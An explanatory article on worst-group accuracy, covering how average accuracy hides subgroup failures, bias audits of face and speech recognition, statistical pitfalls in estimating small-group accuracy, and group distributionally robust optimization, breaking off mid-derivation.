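# Worst-group accuracy: how average accuracy hides failures on subpopulations, and what group DRO and the WILDS benchmark showed

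## How an average hides a group's errors

Worst-group accuracy is a machine-learning model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. The more familiar measure, average accuracy, is the share of all test examples that the model gets right. The two can differ widely, so a model may label 97% of photographs correctly and still mislabel 40% of those in one small category. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported gaps of this size in ordinary neural networks. It also studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that aims to narrow these gaps by reducing the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. WILDS later extended the measurement to a collection of datasets from real applications.

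### Classifiers, test sets and averages

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For a photograph of a bird, the list might be "waterbird" and "landbird". Rather than write the rules by hand, developers collect correctly labelled examples, called the training set, and use an optimization procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to fit them. They then count how often the model is right on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used in training but usually come from the same source. This is good practice for most purposes, but it means the test set will contain the same proportions and coincidences as the training set.

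The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Each training example has a loss, a number close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label and larger the more confidence it places in a wrong one. ERM looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

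Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss.

A group is a subset of the data that somebody has defined by an attribute, a label or both, such as "waterbirds photographed on land". Suppose every test example belongs to exactly one group. Write $p_g$ for group *g*'s share of the test set and $A_g$ for the model's accuracy on it. Then the average accuracy is

$$A = \sum_{g} p_g A_g$$

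Average accuracy weights accuracy on each group *g* by that group's share of the test set, $p_g$. For any model, if accuracy on group *g* drops by *d* points and accuracy on the other groups stays the same, the average drops by $p_g \times d$ points. If a group makes up 1% of the test set, accuracy on it can fall from 100% to 0% and lower the average by only one point.

The formula also limits what anyone can infer from a good average. A model with average accuracy *A* gets a fraction 1 − *A* of the examples wrong. If a group makes up less than that fraction of the data, the model could get every one of its members wrong and still reach the same average. At an average of 97.3%, for example, accuracy on any group below 2.7% of the data could be anything from 0 to 100%.

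Empirical risk minimization (ERM) has the same problem, because the training loss it minimizes is also the sum, over groups, of each group's share of the data times its average loss. A small group therefore has as little influence on training as it has on average accuracy.

Average accuracy can mislead because models often do worse on some groups than on others. One common reason is a spurious correlation, which is an association between an attribute and the label that holds for most training examples but fails in some groups. For example, most waterbirds in a photo collection will have water behind them. The shape of the bill is a core feature, one that reflects the label itself, while the water is a spurious feature. A model that relies on the water will be right most of the time but will misclassify a duck on a lawn.

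### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues studied three datasets in which they knew the spurious attribute beforehand and defined one group for each combination of attribute and label.

They built the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection, which included an exact outline of every bird, and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set of 4,795 images, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. These figures imply roughly 3,490 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 180 landbirds on water.

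Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 examples, or 1.2%. If a model gets 40% of them wrong, those errors lower its average accuracy by 0.012 × 40 points, which is less than half a point. If it made no other mistakes, its average accuracy would be 99.5%.

A classifier that based its prediction only on the background would correctly classify 95% of images if the groups appeared in their training proportions, but none in two of the four groups. A real network can behave similarly. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training after one pass through the Waterbirds images, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%.

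The researchers who made Waterbirds chose which background to paste each bird onto, so in the test set they split each kind of bird evenly between land and water. This gave them enough examples of the rare combinations to measure. An unweighted average over the test set would reflect this even split rather than the training mix, and the background-only classifier would score 50% on it. The average accuracy reported for Waterbirds is therefore the weighted sum above, with accuracy measured on each test group and weighted by that group's share of the *training* set.

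CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because of how crowdworkers wrote the pairs, contradictory ones are much more likely than others to contain a negation word. A model can therefore label many pairs correctly by answering "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. That shortcut fails on a pair like "The shop was empty" and "There was nobody in the shop", where the second sentence follows from the first. Such entailments with a negation word are the smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of 206,175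 training examples. Researchers could reach the official MultiNLI test set only through an online leaderboard that gave no accuracies by group, so Sagawa and colleagues had to reshuffle the public data and make their own split.

They then trained standard pretrained models with ERM, using ResNet-50, an image network, for the two photo datasets and BERT, a language model, for the sentence pairs. They trained until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly.

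| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The starkest result is on CelebA, where the model scored almost 95% overall but did worse on one group than random guessing between the two labels would. If that group was the blond men, and if they are about as rare in the test set as in training, those errors lowered the average by about half a point. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is much smaller on MultiNLI, 17 points compared with 54, but the lower average there already gives more reason to doubt the model.

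The same models were right at least 99.9% of the time on every group of training examples. The failures appeared only on new examples, so checking accuracy on the training data would not have revealed them.

Better tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Sagawa and colleagues also ran ERM over a wider range of settings, stopping each run when worst-group accuracy peaked on held-out data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, with averages almost unchanged. Estimates for small groups are noisy, and the CelebA figure has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, but noise cannot plausibly explain a gap of 47 points.

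### Audits of commercial products

Researchers chose the groups in these three datasets knowing where models were likely to make errors, and in Waterbirds they created the correlation themselves. Two audits found evidence that similar failures occur in commercial products, and neither needed access to the training data.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing face benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and they counted types IV to VI as darker.

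In tests run in April and May 2017, the three services had overall accuracies of 93.7% (Microsoft), 90.0% (Face++) and 87.9% (IBM). Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, respectively, while none exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. (The paper labels its error rate "1 − PPV", which normally means the share of wrong answers among faces *given* a certain label, but its discussion treats the figure as the share of each group that a service got wrong.) Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but 61% to 72% of each service's mistakes.

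Any lower quality in the African portraits, such as more variation in pose and lighting, can't be the main explanation for the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and covered the widest range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%.

The averages in this audit look mediocre because the benchmark includes so many darker-skinned women. The same services could have looked much better on an older benchmark. IJB-A, a face dataset released by the US government in 2015, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men. The table weights IBM's accuracies in the audit by IJB-A's proportions.

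| Group | Share of the parliamentary portraits | Share of IJB-A | IBM's accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 65.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 92.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 99.7% |
| **IBM's average with these shares** | **about 88%** | **about 95%** | |

The average rises seven points between the two columns, although each group's accuracy stays the same. The calculation shows only the effect of changing the mix of people. IBM's real score on IJB-A might well have been lower than 95%, because its photographs are harder to classify than official portraits.

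In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through the transcription services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by age, gender and length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio. They measured word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. A lower rate is better, and it averages over groups the same way accuracy does.

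Across the five services, the average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The rates were 0.27 and 0.15 for the best service, Microsoft's, and 0.45 and 0.23 for the worst, Apple's. These averages over snippets understate how often a transcript was unusable. If unusable means that more than half the words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, so word choice doesn't explain it.

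### Gaps in recent systems

Both audits are out of date because the companies replaced the models behind those services long ago. More recent measurements exist, with the most available for speech.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available speech recognition models, including several that pair an audio encoder with a large language model. One test set, Fair-Speech, contains about 26,470 recordings of Americans who all read from the same list of sentences, so differences in vocabulary don't affect the comparison. Black speakers had the highest word error rate of the seven ethnic groups in all nine models. The difference from white speakers was too large to attribute to sampling error in every model except the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech model, which had an error rate of 10.25% for Black speakers and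 9.42% for white speakers.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model on Fair-Speech. It got 1.60% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark without demographic labels, and 4.73% wrong on Fair-Speech. Within Fair-Speech, its error rate was 2.79% for white speakers and 8.45% for Black speakers. The error rate for Black speakers was therefore about five times what the LibriSpeech score alone would suggest.

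Black speakers contribute more recordings to Fair-Speech than any other ethnic group. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), another study of speech models on this dataset, counts 7,799 recordings from them out of 26,417. At that share, they account for roughly half of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's errors. The worst group can be the largest one, and its errors then move the average, but the average still doesn't show which group's words the model gets wrong.

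Since 2020, the gap between Black and white speakers' error rates appears to have narrowed in percentage points, from 16 to under 6 for the best model now, but widened as a ratio, from 1.8 to 3. Neither comparison establishes a trend because the recordings differ too much, with free conversation in one study and read sentences in the other. But the difference and the ratio can also lead to different conclusions within the newer study. Wav2Vec2, the oldest design tested, had the smallest ratio between its best and worst groups, 1.58, because its error rates were high for every group, including 41.6% for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the difference and the ratio, which seems right.

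On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, moving from the medium to the large version of Whisper cut the overall word error rate from 12.59% to 10.96%. For speakers with an Indian accent, however, the error rate rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. The large version had started to insert words that nobody had spoken, and in one case it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Only 511 of the roughly 16,400 test recordings, about 3%, were Indian-accented, so the six-point increase added only about 0.2 points to the overall error rate and was outweighed by improvements for other speakers. A developer choosing between the two versions by their average error rate would have picked the one that was worse for speakers with an Indian accent.

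Current commercial voice assistants show smaller gaps than those on Waterbirds, though not negligible ones. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports how accurately OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered spoken questions. With a General American accent, accuracy was 93.8% and 94.6%, respectively. With a Mandarin accent it was 88.1% and 89.8%, and Indian and Spanish accents fell in between. Because of this gap of five or six points, a Mandarin-accented question was nearly twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one in a General American accent.

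The result of an audit also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, found that IBM's transcription service had a word error rate of 21% for both African American and white speakers from the Pacific Northwest, and 35% for Chicano speakers. They tested only four speakers per group, in 2022, so the figures are weak estimates of the service's error rates. But the figures illustrate how a comparison of two groups can show no gap while a third group has a much higher error rate.

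The last case is face recognition in police work. British forces run around 25,000 searches a month in which an algorithm compares a picture, such as one from a security camera, with some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that when the person was in the database, the algorithm returned the right match in over 99% of searches. That figure covers missed matches but not false matches, in which the search returns somebody else. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* quotes false-match rates from the test report of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the testers obtained these rates at a lower accuracy setting, so the rates may overstate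 what happens in routine use. At the setting police use, the Home Office acknowledges a higher risk of false matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and it has bought a replacement algorithm.

The 5.5% is an average too. For Black men the rate was 0.4%, and for Black women it was 9.9%.

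## Measuring accuracy on the worst group

In the police test, separating Black women from Black men raised the highest false-match rate for any group from 5.5% to 9.9%, even though the algorithm was the same. Every worst-group figure depends on which groups are compared, so the definition of worst-group accuracy starts with a list of groups.

Call the list $\mathcal{G}$, and let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group *g*. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its expected value in a group is that group's error rate. Worst-group error is the highest of these rates:

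$$\text{Err}_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x) \neq y\}\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the label the model gives to input $x$. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies $A_g$, which equals one minus the highest group error rate.

Sagawa and colleagues derive this kind of maximum by asking how high a model's expected loss could go if the groups could appear in any proportions at test time. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so the worst possible mix consists entirely of the worst group. Likewise, if worst-group accuracy is 60%, no change in the groups' proportions can push average accuracy below 60%. This limit holds only while the examples within each group stay the same, and a new camera could change them enough to push accuracy below it.

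### What the variants reward

Benchmarks adapt this definition to their data, and WILDS uses several versions of it.

One version of worst-group accuracy, for classifiers that flag toxic online comments, uses the comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Each identity has a true positive rate (the share of toxic comments flagged) and a true negative rate (the share of harmless comments left alone), and the score is the lowest of the 16 rates. A classifier could score well on plain accuracy for each identity without detecting any toxic comments. If 10% of the comments mentioning an identity are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything is right on 90% of them, but its true positive rate is zero. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

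A model that labels land use in satellite images can be scored by its lowest accuracy among five world regions. It scores well by working about equally well in all of them. But each region's accuracy is an average over 62 land-use categories, so a model could miss a rare category in every region with little effect on its score.

A dataset of product reviews may have thousands of users, each with a modest number of reviews. The lowest accuracy for any user would mostly reflect bad luck in a small sample. The tenth percentile is more stable. It is the accuracy a tenth of the way up when users are ranked from lowest to highest accuracy, and each user counts equally, however many reviews they wrote. The drawback is that it doesn't measure how far accuracy falls below that point. A model that got every review wrong for 9% of users could score the same as one that was almost as accurate for them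 as for the user at the tenth percentile.

These measures all require knowing which group each example belongs to. Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, requires only the labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found worst-class accuracy surprisingly effective for choosing among models when group labels are missing. But it can overestimate worst-group accuracy. When each group combines a label with an attribute, accuracy on a label is an average over the groups that share it, so it can't be lower than the accuracy on the worst of them. Suppose a model recognizes every waterbird on water and 60% of those on land. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, as in the Waterbirds training set, its accuracy on the waterbird class is 98%.

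Yang and colleagues also report a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of examples given a label that actually belong to it, and it can be low even when every group's accuracy is high. If a label applies to 10% of examples, a model that is right on 90% of those and 90% of the others has a worst-class accuracy of 90%, but half of the examples it assigns to the rare label don't belong there. A more cautious model that finds only 70% of the rare examples, but is right on 99% of the others, has a precision of 89% on that label. Ranking by worst-group accuracy favours the first model, which is a poor choice where false alarms do serious harm.

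### Subpopulations without a fixed list

The people a model serves worst may not match any group on the list. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do without one. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes *Z*, which can include continuous ones such as age, and a minimum share α of the data. The measure is the highest average loss over every subpopulation that *Z* can define and that makes up at least α of the data:

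$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q_Z \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q_Z}[\mu(Z)], \qquad \mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta(X), Y) \mid Z]$$

The function $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss among examples with the same attributes $Z$. The set $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains the distribution $Q_Z$ of every slice that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Formally, the whole population splits as $P_Z = aQ_Z + (1-a)Q'_Z$ with $a \geq \alpha$, where $Q'_Z$ is the distribution of the rest.

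There are infinitely many such slices, but finding the worst one is simple. Rank all examples by μ(*Z*), take the top α of them and average. Finance has a name for this tail average, conditional value at risk (CVaR), where it means the average loss in the worst α of outcomes. It also has a form that is easier to compute:

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

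The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and the best η is the value of μ(*Z*) at the edge of the tail.

Suppose *Z* is an age band with four values. The bands make up 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the data and have error rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 4%.

| Minimum share α | Worst average error $W_\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% |

At α = 5% the measure equals the worst-group error, and at 100% it equals the ordinary average. At 10% the worst slice contains all of the worst band and a third of the next-worst.

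An evaluator can read the table from right to left to get what Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. The evaluator sets the highest acceptable loss $\bar{\ell}$ and finds the smallest share at which the model stays within it, $\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \leq \bar{\ell}\}$. With a limit of 25% error, α* is 20% here, so the error rate is at most 25% on every subpopulation that *Z* can define and that makes up at least a fifth of the data. A smaller α* is better. If α* is above 50%, the model exceeds the limit on some subpopulation that makes up more than half of the data.

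The result depends heavily on *Z*. If *Z* includes the whole input and the correct label, a slice can contain only the model's mistakes, so a classifier with 5% average error has $W_{0.05}$ = 100%. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a familiar group as a guide for choosing α. In a dataset of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group of patients aged 50 or over was about 5% of the total, so α = 5% covers every group of that size.

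Estimating $W_\alpha$ takes care because the data contain one loss per example, not the average loss for everyone with the same attributes. Li and colleagues divide the data into parts. On all parts but one, they train a second model to predict the loss from *Z* and find the cut-off for the top α of its predictions. On the remaining part, they average the predictions above the cut-off and add a correction based on how far the actual losses for those examples differ from the predicted ones. They repeat this with each part in turn and average the results. Under some conditions on how quickly the second model improves with more data, this also gives a valid confidence interval in large samples.

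The corrected estimate is roughly the actual average loss on the held-out examples that the second model ranked as worst. If the second model ranks badly, it will select the wrong examples, and the classifier will look safer than it is.

On the warfarin data, with 4,788 patients, Li and colleagues found that a linear model for predicting the dose did about as well as three alternatives at every α they tried. But for all four, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. They also compared four classifiers of satellite images with accuracies of 59% to 61% on images from the training period. A model trained with invariant risk minimization had the lowest average loss, but a model built on CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, had the lowest worst-case loss. On later images, the CLIP model was the most accurate both overall, at 56% compared with 51%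 to 53% for the others, and in Africa, at 38% compared with 31% to 33%. This is encouraging, but four models on one dataset are weak evidence that $W_\alpha$ predicts future performance.

### Standard errors and the Waterbirds average

Any measured accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of examples. If a group has *n* independent test examples and accuracy *A*, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

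The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images, including 642 of waterbirds on land. If a model classifies 60% of those 642 correctly, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors either side) runs from 56% to 64%. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 68 such images. The standard error would be 5.9 points and the interval would run from 48% to 72%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre result from a very poor one.

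The even split between backgrounds avoids this problem but distorts the raw average, so Sagawa and colleagues report the weighted average. A model that is always right when a bird is on its usual background and right 60% of the time otherwise would have a raw average of 80% on this test set. Its weighted average would be 98%, which is what a developer would see on new data with the same mix as the training set.

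The group DRO paper couldn't create more rare examples for MultiNLI, so it used a new split that put 30% of the data in the test set instead of the usual 5%. If entailments with a negation word are as common there as in training, the test set has about 910 of them rather than 150, which cuts the standard error of accuracy on that group from 3.9 points to 1.6.

The Wald interval, which extends two standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, is unreliable in very small groups. If a model gets ten out of ten examples right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval instead gives the range of true accuracies compatible with the result, which for ten out of ten is 72% to 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that for the same reason a Wald test can find differences between groups that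 don't exist, and proposes a Bayesian test for small counts. In the simulations of *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which concerns clinical models, 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of ten and 95.6% in groups of 200. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models by subgroup, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy.

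### Crossing attributes

Combining attributes quickly produces many small groups. The number of groups is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, so each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles it. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained with five such attributes and the hair label, which makes 64 groups, but they reported worst-group accuracy over only the original four groups. The test set has 19,962 images, or about 310 on average for each of the 64 groups.

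Real groups are rarely equal in size, which makes the problem worse. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew test sets of 5,000 patients from the hospital records of people with diabetes. Two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups, with an average of 156 patients each. But eight groups had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

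| Group | Patients | Standard error if accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| Women | 2,689 | 0.8 points |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 1.6 points |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 16.3 points |

Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". *meval*, for example, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. This makes the statistics more reliable, but as Herlihy and colleagues point out, it can exclude the people most likely to suffer a combined disadvantage from the analysis.

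### The lowest of many estimates

Even if each group's estimate is unbiased, the lowest one is biased downward. Some groups will have unlucky samples, and taking the minimum tends to select them. For *K* groups with the same true accuracy *A* and *n* independent examples each, the expected minimum is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat{A}_g\Big] \approx A - c_K \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 groups, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The next table applies this to a model with a true accuracy of 80% in every group and a test set of 3,200 examples. The last row allows for the skew of small samples, which lowers the minimum a little further.

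| Groups | Examples per group | Standard error | Expected lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 1.4 points | 78.5% |
| 16 | 200 | 2.8 points | 75% |
| 64 | 50 | 5.7 points | 66% |

The model is the same in every row, but an auditor using 64 groups would report a worst-group accuracy 14 points below the average. For the same reason, one model can look less fair than another only because someone tested it on more groups.

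Noise also lowers the observed tenth percentile, but this bias doesn't keep growing with the number of users. If every user had a true accuracy of 80% and 100 reviews, the observed tenth percentile would be about 75% whether there were a thousand users or a million.

The bias nearly vanishes when one group is far below the rest, because that group then has the lowest measured accuracy almost every time. The bias therefore can't explain the CelebA result from the previous section, where accuracy was 41% on the worst of four groups and 95% on average. A difference of two or three points in worst-group accuracy between training methods deserves more suspicion.

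Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six summaries of group differences they examined exaggerate them, including the gap between the best and worst groups. For the variance between groups they could calculate the excess exactly. With $\sigma_k$ as the standard error for group *k*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

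so subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. Intervals are harder. The usual method is bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test set from itself many times to see how much the result varies, and each redraw adds a second layer of noise. In a simulation of 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, Lum and colleagues found that none of 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. After they subtracted both layers of noise, 99.7% did.

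They then trained a classifier on census records to predict who earned over $50,000. Ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in its true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero, which doesn't establish that the rates are equal. The smallest of the eight age bands had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test set. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates in their diabetes data, and they concluded that their samples were too small to determine whether the rates varied.

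### Correcting for selection and small samples

The simplest safeguard is to widen the intervals. If an auditor calculates 95% intervals for 16 independent groups, there is a 56% chance that at least one will miss the true value. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For groups of 200 at 80% accuracy, it widens each interval from about ±5.5 percentage points to ±8.4. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) combines this correction with Wilson intervals and tests each subgroup against everyone outside it. That comparison is cleaner than one with the overall average, which includes the subgroup's own examples.

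Another approach is to choose the worst group on one half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other. In the example with 16 equal groups, the second measurement averages the correct 80%, but its standard error is 4 points because only 100 of the group's examples remain. The chosen group may also not be the true worst one, in which case the result overestimates worst-group accuracy.

Researchers who analyse medical treatments face the same problem in reverse when they pick out the patients who seem to benefit most. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) simulates what happens when researchers select and evaluate a subgroup on the same data. A lower bound that should have held 95% of the time held only 87% to 92%. Two bounds that correct for the selection while still using all the data held 93% to 97% of the time.

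Shrinkage addresses the noise in each estimate by pulling small groups toward the overall average. One version that Herlihy and colleagues tested is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \bar{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}\,(\hat{A}_g - \bar{\mu})$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the overall average, τ is the estimated spread of true accuracies between groups, and $\sigma^2/n_g$ is the squared standard error. Suppose the average is 80%, τ is 5 points and σ is 0.4. A group with an observed accuracy of 60% gets an estimate of about 74% if it has 25 examples and 63% if it has 400.

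Herlihy and colleagues' method is a regression that also uses data from related groups, so an estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. Over 20 samples of 5,000 patients, both this method and simple shrinkage were much more accurate than separate group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) adds information from outside the test set. When several organizations use the same model, each can share its group averages and sizes without sharing the underlying records. Data from even one other organization improved the estimates.

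These methods reduce the typical error across all groups, which doesn't quite suit a search for the worst group. If a model fails in one small group but works well in every similar one, shrinkage will pull that group's estimate up toward the others and may hide the failure. It makes sense to report the raw figure and its interval alongside the adjusted one. A precise estimate requires more examples from the group itself. At 60% accuracy, a standard error of two percentage points takes 600 examples.

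## Training to reduce the worst group's loss

An evaluator can measure worst-group accuracy on any model, however it was trained. Group DRO trains a model to minimize a closely related quantity, the highest group loss. It uses loss rather than accuracy because a tiny change in a model's parameters usually changes none of its predicted labels, so accuracy gives an optimizer no direction to move in.

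### Choosing the uncertainty set

ERM prepares a model for test data that resemble its training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the broader framework behind group DRO, prepares it for a whole set of distributions that it might face. This set, written $\mathcal{Q}$, is the uncertainty set. Write $L_Q(\theta)$ for the model's expected loss on a distribution *Q*. DRO looks for the parameters that make this loss as low as possible on the least favourable distribution in the set:

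$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(\theta)$$

If the test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's expected loss on it can't exceed the inner value. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how $\mathcal{Q}$ is chosen. A small set may leave out the shift that actually happens, but enlarging it means also training the model for distributions that won't occur in practice.

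One common choice is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance δ of the training distribution. The distance is a divergence, a number that grows as two distributions differ more. A ball can be defined without knowing the groups. Training then minimises the loss under whichever reweighting of individual training examples makes it highest, with a limit only on the total amount of reweighting. This reweighting favours the hardest and strangest examples, even if no real source would produce that mixture.

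The problem is worse for classifiers. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for a broad family of divergences, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over the ball gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, as long as the worst case is below 100%. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the opponent moves as much weight as possible onto the wrong ones, and the worst-case error depends only on their total share. If the opponent can multiply any example's weight by up to five, a classifier with 4% error has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 10% error has 50%, whether the errors are spread evenly or all fall on one small group.

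Training uses a smoother loss than a count of errors, so this result doesn't carry over exactly. But Hu and colleagues also showed that, for binary classifiers, a solution to the robust training problem also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers without making the classifier more robust to a shift.

Their remedy was to restrict the opponent. The user divides the training data into groups, for example by label or by the time and place of collection, and the opponent may change only the groups' proportions. For one divergence, and a small enough δ, the worst-case error then has a simple form:

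$$R_{\text{worst}} = R + \sqrt{\delta} \cdot \sqrt{\sum_{g} p_g (R_g - R)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary error rate, $R_g$ is the error rate in group $g$, and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data. The second square root is the standard deviation of the error rates across groups, so this objective penalizes uneven performance.

If one group has 90% of the data and 5% error, and another has 10% of the data and 35% error, the average error is 8% and the standard deviation is 9 percentage points. With δ = 0.5, the opponent can raise the small group's share from 10% to 31%, which gives a worst-case error of about 14%. With δ = 9, the worst-case error is 35% because the opponent can reduce the large group's share to zero.

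Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the labels as groups and δ = 0.5. The group-based method had the lowest worst-case error on seven of them. On a census dataset for predicting who has a high income, it cut worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Reweighting individual examples left the worst-case error at 30.4%.

### All mixtures of known groups

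Group DRO removes the limit δ and allows the groups in any proportions. With *m* groups, the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q \in \Delta_m \Big\}$$

where $\Delta_m$ contains every list of *m* non-negative weights that add up to 1. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss in group *g*. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, which is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The problem therefore becomes

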